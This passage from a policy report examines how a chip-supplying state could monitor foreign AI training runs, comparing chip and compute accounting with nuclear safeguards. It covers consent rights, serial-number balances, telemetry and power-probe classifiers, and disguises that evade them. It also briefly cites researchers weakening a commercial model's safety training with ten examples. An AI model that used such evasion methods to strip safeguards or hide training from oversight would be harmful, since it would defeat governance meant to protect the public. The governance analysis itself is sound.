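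Without a rule on altered versions, a developer could also change a trained model's weights slightly and claim to have made a new model. BIS therefore included foreign-made models that someone had fine-tuned or quantized (stored with less precise weights so that they run on cheaper hardware). The clause is less clear about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one's answers. If the developer distilled a small model on Chinese chips, no American chip would have directly produced the new weights.

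The foreign direct product rule applied when weights were transferred to another party or crossed a border, and training alone did not trigger it. A developer that kept the weights in its own data centre and sold access over the internet would have had nothing to declare under it. If a developer asks to transfer weights, the supplier learns who trained the model and roughly how large the run was, but only after the run has ended. An undeclared transfer might leave no sign, because copying a file doesn't remove the original.

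### The US control on model weights

The new clause was part of a wider control on model weights, listed under the export classification ECCN 4E091. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the control applied to closed-weight models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it did not cover closed-weight models below that level or any open-weight models.

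The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the control with assessments from US intelligence and homeland security officials, who expected advanced models to support military uses and cyberattacks and to make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. A control on chips alone would also have left a gap, since a company that couldn't buy the chips might still have obtained a finished model from someone who could.

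The threshold could rise over time, because the control exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have been exempt. This made sense as a limit on exports, since there is little point in restricting a model if anyone can download an equally good one. But a supplier that wants to see large training runs would need a threshold that doesn't rise whenever someone publishes a better model.

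Developers could ask BIS to confirm that a model was below the threshold, and BIS would have learned of a large model from each request. BIS also warned cloud providers to be careful when helping to train a controlled model for a company headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allied countries. The providers were to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

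Companies headquartered in the United States or the allied countries could receive controlled weights without a licence if they met certain security conditions. BIS planned to refuse most applications for recipients headquartered elsewhere. This would have discouraged developers from applying, so the control was better suited to stopping transfers than to learning about them. An approved data centre operator could still deliberately publish weights without breaking the conditions of its status.

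BIS announced the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal before companies had to comply with most of it. According to the law firm Steptoe, most critics objected to the limits on middle-tier countries, which they thought would push those countries towards China. The November 2026 rule removed the control on weights and its foreign direct product rule. Holland & Knight describes the measures that replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing as more targeted. No developer had to apply for a licence to transfer weights, so nobody knows whether foreign developers would have accepted the American claim.

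### A 10²⁶ FLOP run on 50,000 chips

Suppose a company in a host state owns 50,000 imported chips, each with the performance of an H100. Together they have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 792 million, almost exactly what the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country import under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 58 days. The company plans to start on 1 March and finish on 28 April.

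The company will train the model itself, on chips that stay where they are, and keep the weights on site. The supplier will therefore learn of the run only if its rights cover training. How soon it learns depends on whether it requires consent for each run, gives advance consent in return for regular reports, or only has a right to ask:

| Arrangement | When the supplier learns of the run | How much of the run is complete |
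|---|---|---|
| Consent for each run, with an application 60 days before the start | 31 December | None |
| Advance consent, with monthly reports due the next day | 1 April | 54 per cent |
| Advance consent, with half-yearly reports due on 15 July | 15 July | All of it, for 78 days |
| Reports on request only | 31 October, if the developer announces the model in September, the supplier asks on 1 October and the reply takes 30 days | All of it, for about six months |

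If the supplier has to approve each training run, it can question the company while the company still needs its approval. Its officials might ask who will receive the weights, how the company will protect them, and whether a foreign client is paying for the work. They could refuse, or approve the run on condition that the weights stay in the country. If the company later wanted to double the length of the run, it would have to apply again. The supplier would still need other evidence to know whether the run matched the application.

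With advance consent, the supplier approves the site, the developer and a maximum size of run, perhaps a year or more ahead. It then knows that the developer is allowed to train a large model, but not when the training will happen. It can learn the date from the reports only if they have to list training runs. The Diffusion Rule required data centre operators to report their chips and, if they had national status, their customers. In this case, such a report would show the same 50,000 chips and no new customer.

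The frequency of the reports matters as much as their content. A run that starts just after a reporting period begins can go unreported for the whole period, plus the time it takes to file. If monthly reports are due the day after each month ends, the longest delay is about 32 days, so the supplier would always learn of a 58-day run before it ended. If the company had 200,000 chips, the same run would take about two weeks and could easily end before the next report. As companies build larger clusters, a schedule that once gave timely warning may stop doing so. The supplier could avoid this by requiring a brief notice within a day or two of the start of each large run.

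A supplier that has only a right to ask needs a reason to ask. The September announcement provides one here, but a supplier might never think to question a company that kept its model secret. The answer also depends on which records the company has kept. The Diffusion Rule would have required approved operators to keep their compliance records for five years and show them to BIS on request, so BIS could at least have reconstructed an old run.

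### Objections to relying on consent

Consent rights inform a supplier only about uses for which someone requests consent, so a supplier that receives only honest applications may overestimate how much it sees. Ansari finds a similar weakness in existing export controls, which assume that officials can verify how a buyer uses the chips after the sale but don't give them the means to do so. A supplier also can't apply consent rights to chips it doesn't know about. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a US case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

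This objection is largely right about a determined host government. Baker and colleagues therefore separate two tasks: checking that declared uses are what the operator says they are, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. A consent system supplies the declarations for the first task and helps with the second mainly by giving investigators a list of known runs, so they can concentrate on unexplained computing power. It also gives employees a clear rule, so an engineer who works on a large run and learns that the company never applied for consent has something specific to report. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to introduce, but can't say how well these would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

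A review could seriously delay a training run. The State Department normally has 60 days to review a sensitive nuclear request, and a review that long would outlast the 58-day run in the example. Steptoe puts the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, or $1.2 million per day of the run. The company could use its chips for other work while it waited, but its competitors might release their models first.

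A high threshold for consent would exempt most work, because few companies can afford runs of that size. Developers have to plan such runs well ahead, so they could apply while still preparing the data. The supplier could promise an answer within 30 days, the period BIS set itself for complete applications for universal status, and treat a missed deadline as approval. Training plans often change, so the consent should cover a range of sizes and dates. Advance consent would avoid most of the remaining delay, but the supplier would then depend on reports.

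Confidentiality is harder to protect. A competitor that knows the size and timing of a run can estimate when to expect a new model and how good it might be. The supplier state may be home to the developer's main competitors. A developer in the Emirates, for example, might reasonably worry about sending its plans to a government that works closely with American AI companies.

The declaration can leave out the training data, the code and the design of the model, because the supplier can know that a large run is taking place without them. An independent body could hold the details, much as the IAEA keeps countries' inventories confidential. The hardware proposed in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* may eventually reduce the confidentiality problem further, and Baker and colleagues discuss ways to check a computation without revealing the model or the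 data. But much of this technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested, so for now the developer would have to trust whoever received its declaration.

The most fundamental objection is that requiring consent would make the supplier a regulator of foreign research, since training models is one of the main reasons people buy these chips. If the United States had to approve each large run, American officials would decide which models a foreign company or university could build. They might refuse an application in order to protect an American competitor and cite national security as the reason.

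An agreement could limit the grounds for refusal to, for example, poor security for the weights or a hidden customer from a restricted country. Nuclear negotiations offer some precedent for adapting the terms to the partner. According to the National Academies, negotiators work out how each partner will meet the nine conditions, so the State Department can look for alternatives the partner can accept. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with checks that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

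The supplier could also give up the veto and require only advance notice. If the company in the example had to notify the supplier 60 days before the run, the supplier would learn the same facts on the same date as from an application for consent. It would lose some leverage, because a company that needs no approval has less reason to answer further questions. But a host state might accept a duty to notify more readily than a foreign veto over its research, and companies would have less reason to hide their runs.

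## Can chips and computing be accounted for like uranium?

A supplier can't tell whether a host state has declared all its training runs without something to compare the declarations with, and nuclear inspectors use the material balance for this. A chip supplier could keep two balances, one of the chips in the host state and one of the computing they do. The chip balance can be more exact than most nuclear accounts because every chip is an item with a serial number. The computing balance is always an estimate, but a supplier needs it to notice a training run.

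### Counting the chips

For a host state, the chip balance over a year is:

Missing chips = (opening stock + imports − exports − retirements) − chips counted

Transfers between two operators in the same country cancel out in the national total, but each operator has to record them in its own balance.

Suppose a host state starts the year with 60,000 AI chips, imports 45,000, sends 4,000 abroad and retires 400. It should end the year with 100,600. If inspectors find 100,000, either 600 chips are missing or the records are wrong, and the serial numbers show which 600 to look for.

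Retirements need the most care, because an operator could report a working chip as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 advanced chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate a country with 100,000 chips would retire about 450 a year. A claim of 4,000 would stand out, and the supplier could ask to see the broken chips.

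If exporters and operators both reported serial numbers, the supplier could match the two lists and follow up on the differences:

| Where the serial number appears | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Exporter's report only | Late delivery, clerical error or diversion |
| Operator's inventory only | Second-hand purchase, smuggling from another country, or an exporter's omission |
| Two operators' inventories | A sale that the seller didn't record, or a copied label |
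| An inventory, but no manufacturer's records | Typing error or counterfeit |

The United States can't account for chips this way yet, because BIS has records of deliveries but no current inventories. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its general record-keeping rules don't require operators to keep inventory logs. However, when they published their paper in September 2026, BIS did require pre-approved data centres to keep such logs and submit half-yearly reports.

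*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry with a chain of custody for each chip. The registry could start at the factory, since fewer than two dozen plants made chips at this level of technology in 2023, according to Ansari. If smugglers took chips out of one country, the registry would show a shortage there even if the receiving country reported nothing.

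Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips on an inventory are gone, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 are gone, the same sample has a 26 per cent chance, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for a 95 per cent chance. They could also verify the identity of some chips using the secret key that the manufacturer stores in each one, which is harder to fake than a label.

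Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random return requests. The supplier picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there check that it is genuine and send it back. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country in time. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, and the supplier would first need a registry of who owns which chip.

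### Checking locations by signal delay

Between inspections, a supplier could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to servers at known places, called landmarks. The chip signs each reply with its secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 8 milliseconds puts the chip within about 800 km of the landmark. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how replies to several landmarks can narrow the area.

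Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and routers add delays. The supplier therefore has to allow for the slowest legitimate reply, and *5G CATS* (2026) points out that every millisecond of allowance adds about 100 km of uncertainty. The method can distinguish between distant countries, but usually not between two data centres in the same region.

Engineers have already built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for a newer generation of chips, but there are few published error rates. In a test reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), delay measurements were consistent with a machine's true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false locations around the world. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and covered only one machine. *5G CATS* proposes a check over mobile networks that reduced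 the variation in reply times to 2.60 milliseconds. In a simulation, this was enough to reject every reply that had taken a 300 km detour through fibre.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, who relies on the same earlier study, gives a total below $1 million over several years. Both estimates are small compared with the value of the chips.

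The check doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they have to be switched on and connected. It also depends on each chip's key staying secret, since anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Compliant chips will also sometimes fail because of network problems. *5G CATS* therefore suggests that a failed check should only suspend a chip until it passes again, instead of disabling it permanently.

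### How much computing do the chips do?

The second account measures work in FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula that a cloud provider could use for each customer:

Computing done = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, it does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. The table applies the same assumptions to larger numbers of chips:

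| Number of H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 758 (the threshold of 12 million TPP) | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 10.6 years |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 8 years |
| 32,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 29 days |

These figures suggest that chip accounting can work with larger gaps than nuclear accounting. At the reprocessing plant described earlier, 1 per cent of the annual plutonium was enough for ten bombs. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips went missing, whoever had them could complete only about 3 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days. A supplier that can account for 99 per cent of the chips can therefore be fairly confident that nobody is using the missing ones for a run of that size. It can't rule out smaller runs, since the missing 1,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 292 days.

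The number of chips needed falls as the chips improve. The B200 has more than twice the TPP of the H100, so about 14,300 B200s could do the work of 32,500 H100s. The supplier should therefore track total computing power as well as the number of chips.

To find computing that an operator hasn't declared, the supplier would compare two totals:

Unreported computing = computing done − computing declared

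The first total is hard to know precisely because it depends on utilisation. The 100,000 H100s would do 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if utilisation were 30 per cent instead of 40, and 3.8 × 10²⁶ if it were 50 per cent. The difference between these two figures is larger than an entire 10²⁶ FLOP run.

To detect 10²⁶ hidden FLOP under the alarm rules used earlier for plutonium, the supplier needs an estimate with a standard deviation of no more than about 10 per cent of the total. For a million chips, the limit is about 1 per cent. As clusters grow, a run of a given size becomes harder to distinguish from error in the estimate.

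The two sides also have to agree on what to count. In training, a chip first does a forward pass, running data through the model to produce an output. It then does a backward pass to work out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computing, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). To save memory, developers may discard intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again later. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips do four units of work instead of three, so a developer could honestly declare 10²⁶ FLOP for a run that takes about 1.3 × 10²⁶ on the chips.

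The number format matters too, because an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Without common rules for counting operations, honest operators could produce discrepancies as large as a hidden run.

### When every chip is present

Suppose an operator declares that its 100,000 chips run finished models for customers, but uses 30 per cent of them to train a new model. The chip account would still balance, because inspectors would find every chip at the site listed in the operator's records. In 90 days, the 30,000 chips used for training would do about 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times the training computation that Belfield gives for GPT-4, and in another eight days they would pass 10²⁶.

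The computing account might balance as well. If the operator reports the correct total but falsely describes all of it as inference, there is no unreported computing to find.

Inspectors would have little chance of learning from the hardware how a chip had been used. Enrichment leaves traces of uranium that the IAEA can look for by sampling surfaces, and a reactor leaves plutonium in its spent fuel. Training a model leaves no comparable physical residue. A chip used for three months of training looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and its working memory contains only what it processed most recently. The trained model is a file that the operator can store anywhere.

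The supplier therefore has to gather evidence while the chips are working, or make sure the operator keeps reliable records of what the chips did.

### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

Nvidia's chips report telemetry, such as their power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip. They used the recordings to develop a classifier, a program that sorts work into categories. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of training and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training.

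They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. It detected every disguise it had been trained on. Its detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest new disguises, whose designers could study how it worked. Training that ran on several chips at once was easier to detect, at a rate of at least 99.6 per cent. This is promising because large runs need thousands of chips, but the biggest systems in the study had eight.

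If none of the 100,000 chips in a data centre were training a model, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,100 of them at any time, given its error rate of 3.06 per cent. Inspectors couldn't investigate them all. If 30,000 of the chips were training, the classifier would flag about 31,800. If someone disguised the training and the detection rate fell to 43 per cent, it would still flag about 15,000. The supplier might therefore detect a large diversion from the number of flags without being sure about any particular chip. This assumes that the study's error rates hold in a real data centre, which nobody has shown.

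A bigger problem is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the hardware prevents the operator from altering or inventing readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Saleh K. instead looks for signs of use in how quickly a chip completes test calculations and accesses its memory. These tests don't require trusted software on the chip, but they provide only statistical hints about how busy it is and can't yet replace a trustworthy record.

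### Measuring the current from outside

An inspector can measure a chip's electricity supply instead of relying on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power at the end of each step, when the weights are updated.

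Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, each on a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifier recognised at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the drop in power raised recognition under the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. If the same slowdown applied to the 30,000 chips, they would do only 2.8 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of useful training in 90 days.

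A classifier may fail against a disguise that its designers didn't foresee. To address this, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current an H200 drew during permitted work, then had a program raise an alarm whenever the current stopped resembling those recordings. The program needs no examples of AI training. This method is closer to a nuclear inspector's because it tests whether the operator is doing what it declared.

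In one test, training took place in 188 short episodes between periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Inspectors could tolerate that rate for a single chip, but across 100,000 chips it would mean about 11,000 false alarms an hour. However, one alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. The model was also small, with 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test the monitor against an operator who adjusted the disguise to evade it.

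The reference recordings have to be complete and free of training. When Kimpson left out the recordings of an idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake at once. But if some training gets into the reference, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can run a known training job to see whether the alarm goes off, but this would have exposed only some of the faulty references in the study.

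Large training runs are easier for inspectors to detect because they occupy so many chips. If 30 per cent of the chips are training, ten probes on randomly chosen chips have a 97 per cent chance of covering at least one chip that is training. However, this works only if the operator can't tell which chips have probes, and a clamp on a cable is easy to see. Inspectors would have to put a probe on every chip or be able to move the probes without warning.

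### Electricity meters for the whole site

One meter for a rack or building is much easier to install and protect than thousands of probes. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that even the load of 10,000 H100s, about 10 megawatts, doesn't identify a site as an AI data centre. At that rate, the 30,000 chips in the example would draw about 30 megawatts. That would contradict a declaration that they were idle, but it would prove little if the operator had declared heavy inference.

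A more detailed record of power use might reveal the repeating pattern of training, because thousands of chips repeat the same steps together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for finding this pattern with meters that take about ten readings a second. It explains that the pattern is harder to find at the building's meter than at the individual chip, and it tests the method on a model of a data centre's power use.

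*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses the power record to derive an upper limit on how much computing could have taken place, whatever its purpose. Such a limit would suit the computing account well because the supplier could compare it with the operator's declared total.

### Making the declared work add up

A supplier can also rule out a hidden run by verifying enough of the declared work that too little computing is left over for one. The 100,000 chips can do 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The supplier has to verify about 68 per cent of that total to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 97 per cent to rule out one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

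Cloud providers' records are a possible starting point. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which the provider would use its logs to calculate each customer's FLOP, check the sum against the chip-hours it billed, and report the results twice a year. The figures wouldn't show whether a customer had trained a model. The provider's own projects might not appear in the billing records, so the audit would have to include them separately.

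A stronger test is to repeat part of the training run. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used. A verifier later picks a few sections of the run, repeats them from the saved weights and checks that the results match. Repeating 1 per cent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 1,000 H100s about 29 days.

Both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the computation, because these would handle the model and its data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need ways to recognise records fabricated to pass the test.

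The supplier could also limit what the chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could send text to users but couldn't handle the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and switches but wouldn't need to see the operator's code. This limit may become less effective over time. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

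### Chips that certify their own work

The most precise account would come from attestation, a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. The H100 already has the basic parts for this, including a key that the manufacturer builds in and a start-up process that accepts only approved software. But Ansari found that attestation on H100s did not yet cover work spread across several chips, so it couldn't certify a run that used tens of thousands.

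A meter on the chip could count FLOP directly. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak evidence when the operator is dishonest. A more secure design would add a separate processor, in a sealed case, to monitor the chip and sign a record of its work, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. Chips already abroad would have to be replaced or fitted with an external device.

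The host state would also need to trust that the supplier hadn't hidden a way to disable or spy on the chips, and the supplier would need to trust that nobody had tampered with them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. If 100 were compromised, the chance would be less than 10 per cent by the same formula.

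### What the supplier would learn

The methods differ in how much of the operator's business they expose to the supplier:

| Method | What the supplier learns | What else the operator may reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Which chips are there that day | Layout and equipment of the site | In use |
| Signal-delay check | Rough location of each chip | Little | Early versions |
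| Cloud audit | Computing used by each customer | Customer names and usage | Possible within about a year |
| Chip telemetry | Whether training is likely | Power, temperature and memory readings | Tested on up to eight chips; needs secure readings |
| Current probe | Whether training is likely, or whether work matches the declaration | Possibly details of the model | Tested on one chip |
| Site electricity meter | Total power, and perhaps signs of training | Times of heavy use | Meters exist; detection of training is at the research stage |
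| Repeating declared work | Whether the declared jobs are genuine | Code, data and weights, unless the computers are secure | Proposal |
| Metering on the chip | Total FLOP | Little, if the design works | No prototype |

Chip design can reduce some of these disclosures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its own distance from a landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The supplier could then enforce a ban on moving chips to certain countries without learning which building each chip is in.

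Current probes are a harder case. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and even its weights, so an operator might reasonably refuse to let a foreign government make detailed recordings. But Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well when they reduced the readings from 10 million to about 39,000 a second. Inspectors might therefore be able to use a less detailed signal, analyse it inside the data centre, and send the supplier only the alarms.

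## Where does the analogy with nuclear material fail?

A supplier can count exported chips more exactly than plutonium. But nuclear supplier rights also depend on other facts about nuclear material and the institutions that monitor it, and several of these don't hold for chips. Opinions differ on how much this matters. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan for handling advanced AI as a national security problem, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Ansari calls the parallels genuine but lists ways they fail.

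### A customer can use a chip without moving it

Nobody can use uranium or plutonium from a distance. A reactor operator needs the fuel in the reactor, and a weapons programme needs the plutonium in its workshop. A neighbouring country can buy electricity from the reactor, but the plutonium stays in the spent fuel. When nuclear material gets a new user, it therefore usually moves to a new location, and the supplier's right over retransfers applies.

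A chip can gain a new user thousands of kilometres away without leaving its rack, so a right worded like the nuclear one would not apply.

Lawyers can fix much of this by making a change of user, rather than a change of place, the trigger. The US rule of November 2026 already does this for restricted companies, and it treats data centres as linked even if their only link is digital.

The supplier still has to find out who the users are, and a customer can make that difficult by splitting its work. Suppose a restricted company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator provides about 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold of 12 million. Together the 7,000 chips could do about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, roughly as much as GPT-4's training took. Training across ten sites would be less efficient, but it may not need much communication.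 In INTELLECT-1, a distributed run that Ansari cites, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

The ten data centres might well count as linked under the rule. But the customer would have made the link, and each operator might not know about the other nine. Banks have the same problem with customers who split deposits to stay below a reporting limit. If every operator sent the supplier a list of its large customers, the supplier could add up the 7,000 chips, as long as the customer rented them all under names the supplier could connect.

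### Weights can be copied

Nuclear accounting relies on material being in only one place at a time. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store has 8 kg less, and a stocktake may reveal the loss. A host state that returns the plutonium to the supplier no longer has it.

Unlike nuclear material, model weights can be copied. A thief who copies them leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector would find nothing missing. A developer that hands over a model under a right of return could keep a copy. Hendrycks and colleagues compare publishing dangerous weights to publishing a bioweapon "cookbook", which anyone could keep using indefinitely. They also doubt that AI companies can protect their weights against the most capable states without crippling their research, and recommend security that would stop terrorists and disloyal employees.

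Since BIS rescinded its control on model weights, US export rules have covered them only indirectly, through the remote access rule. That rule applies mainly to the service that produces or delivers a model, not to every later copy.

The weights of the largest models can take up terabytes, which Ansari notes may make unauthorised copying easier to detect. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than nine days, giving a monitor time to notice. An employee with a portable drive could still avoid the limit, so the operator would also have to control physical access.

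Gomes proposes tying the most capable models to approved hardware so that stolen copies won't run elsewhere. Researchers have built parts of such a system for ordinary processors, but they fall far short of what a large model would need. One prototype moved protected programs between machines in 0.7 seconds, with up to 16 kilobytes of data, while a one-terabyte model is about 60 million times larger than that. The method also fails if somebody obtains the weights in unprotected form.

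Chip controls limit what someone can do with a stolen copy of a model, because serving a large model to millions of people takes a lot of hardware, but private use takes much less. Gomes points out that free software already lets people run compressed versions of published models on consumer computers, where no cloud provider can monitor them.

A supplier can therefore regulate authorised transfers and make theft harder, but it cannot reverse a leak. This matters less if the supplier mainly wants to know about training runs, because a run takes place before there is a finished model to copy.

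### No agreed line separates peaceful from prohibited training

Nuclear law can single out enrichment and reprocessing because they are distinct industrial steps that need special plants. Enrichment also has a natural scale, so a supplier can set a limit between reactor fuel and highly enriched uranium without judging anyone's intentions.

AI chips have no equivalent. Of two training runs of the same size, on the same hardware and with similar code, one may produce a harmless model and the other a dangerous one. The difference may lie in the data or in what the developer does with the model afterwards.

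Supporters of compute thresholds answer that training compute is a good enough guide to what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. They say the pattern has held across fifteen orders of magnitude and compare it to the way the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb.

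This evidence supports a rough division between small and very large runs. It is much less useful for comparing two runs near a threshold, because a correlation can be very high over such a wide range even if models of similar size differ a lot. Age, for example, predicts height well among people between 2 and 18, but it can't be used to identify the tallest child in a class of ten-year-olds. General tests also don't directly measure how dangerous a model is.

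Governments haven't agreed on a number either. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting requirements for computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s. The licensing rule of November 2026 starts at 758 H100s. The two US figures have different purposes, but neither marks the point at which training becomes dangerous.

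Developers can also add capabilities outside the run that a threshold is meant to cover. Ansari lists four ways that other researchers have identified:

- fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation
- using a large model to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold
- enlarging a model after its initial training
- spending more computation when the model answers questions, for example by generating many answers and picking the best

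A right to approve the start of large training runs would cover some of these cases. If a developer trained a large "teacher" model and released only the smaller model trained from it, the teacher's training would still need consent. Fine-tuning is harder to cover. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, 1 per cent of the compute is 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can do in about a month. Some harmful changes take far less compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Any threshold for chips or FLOP low enough to cover that would also cover almost everything else.

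BIS tried to name a harmless purpose when it excluded recommender systems from the remote access rule. An exclusion like this makes it possible to punish someone for falsely claiming that purpose, but it doesn't help detect the false claim.

Engineers might be able to design chips that separate training from inference more clearly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving chips a separate mode for each and requiring authorisation to switch. This resembles the suppliers' preference for enrichment plants that can't enrich uranium above 20 per cent. Separate modes would help a supplier only while training and inference remain technically distinct, and Ansari warns that they may converge.

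Chemical weapons controls may offer a better model here than nuclear ones. Ansari describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, sorts dual-use chemicals into schedules by risk. Governments could draw up similar lists of AI capabilities. Expert-level virology could be one entry, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with that capability. But inspectors can identify a chemical before anyone makes a weapon from it, while developers may discover a model's abilities only after training it, so such a list would be more useful for controlling releases than for deciding which training runs may begin.

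Without an agreed line between safe and dangerous computing runs, consent rights are harder to justify than reporting duties. A supplier can ask for notice of every run above a certain size without deciding which ones are dangerous, but to refuse a run, it has to explain what is wrong with that run.

### Chips get old and thresholds go out of date

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so it makes sense for US agreements to require safeguards in perpetuity. The amount needed for a bomb also stays much the same because it depends on physics, so inspectors can keep using 8 kg as their measure for decades.

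Newer chips overtake older ones within a few years. An operator needs 758 H100s to pass the threshold of the November 2026 rule but, according to National Law Review, only 223 of the newer B300s. Frontier training runs have grown even faster. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation they use doubled about every six months over 13 years. If this continued, a cluster that could complete a frontier run in 90 days would need almost four years to complete a frontier run from two years later.

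A supplier would be mistaken to stop watching old chips. They still do as many operations as before, and better training methods let developers get more from each operation. An old cluster may therefore be able to train more capable models than it could when it was new, even though it has fallen behind the frontier.

Good measurements of this effect are hard to find because most price data cover running models, not training them. Gomes cites figures showing that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year, which would explain only a factor of two. Most of the remaining 140-fold drop probably came from smaller and better models, more efficient software and price competition. A second set of estimates puts the fall in cost at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on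 the task. None of these figures can be converted directly into a rate for training, but they suggest that a fixed threshold can go out of date quickly.

The table assumes, for illustration, that the training computation needed for a given capability halves every year, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP. It also assumes 40 per cent utilisation.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time needed with 1,000 H100s |
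|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 8 years |
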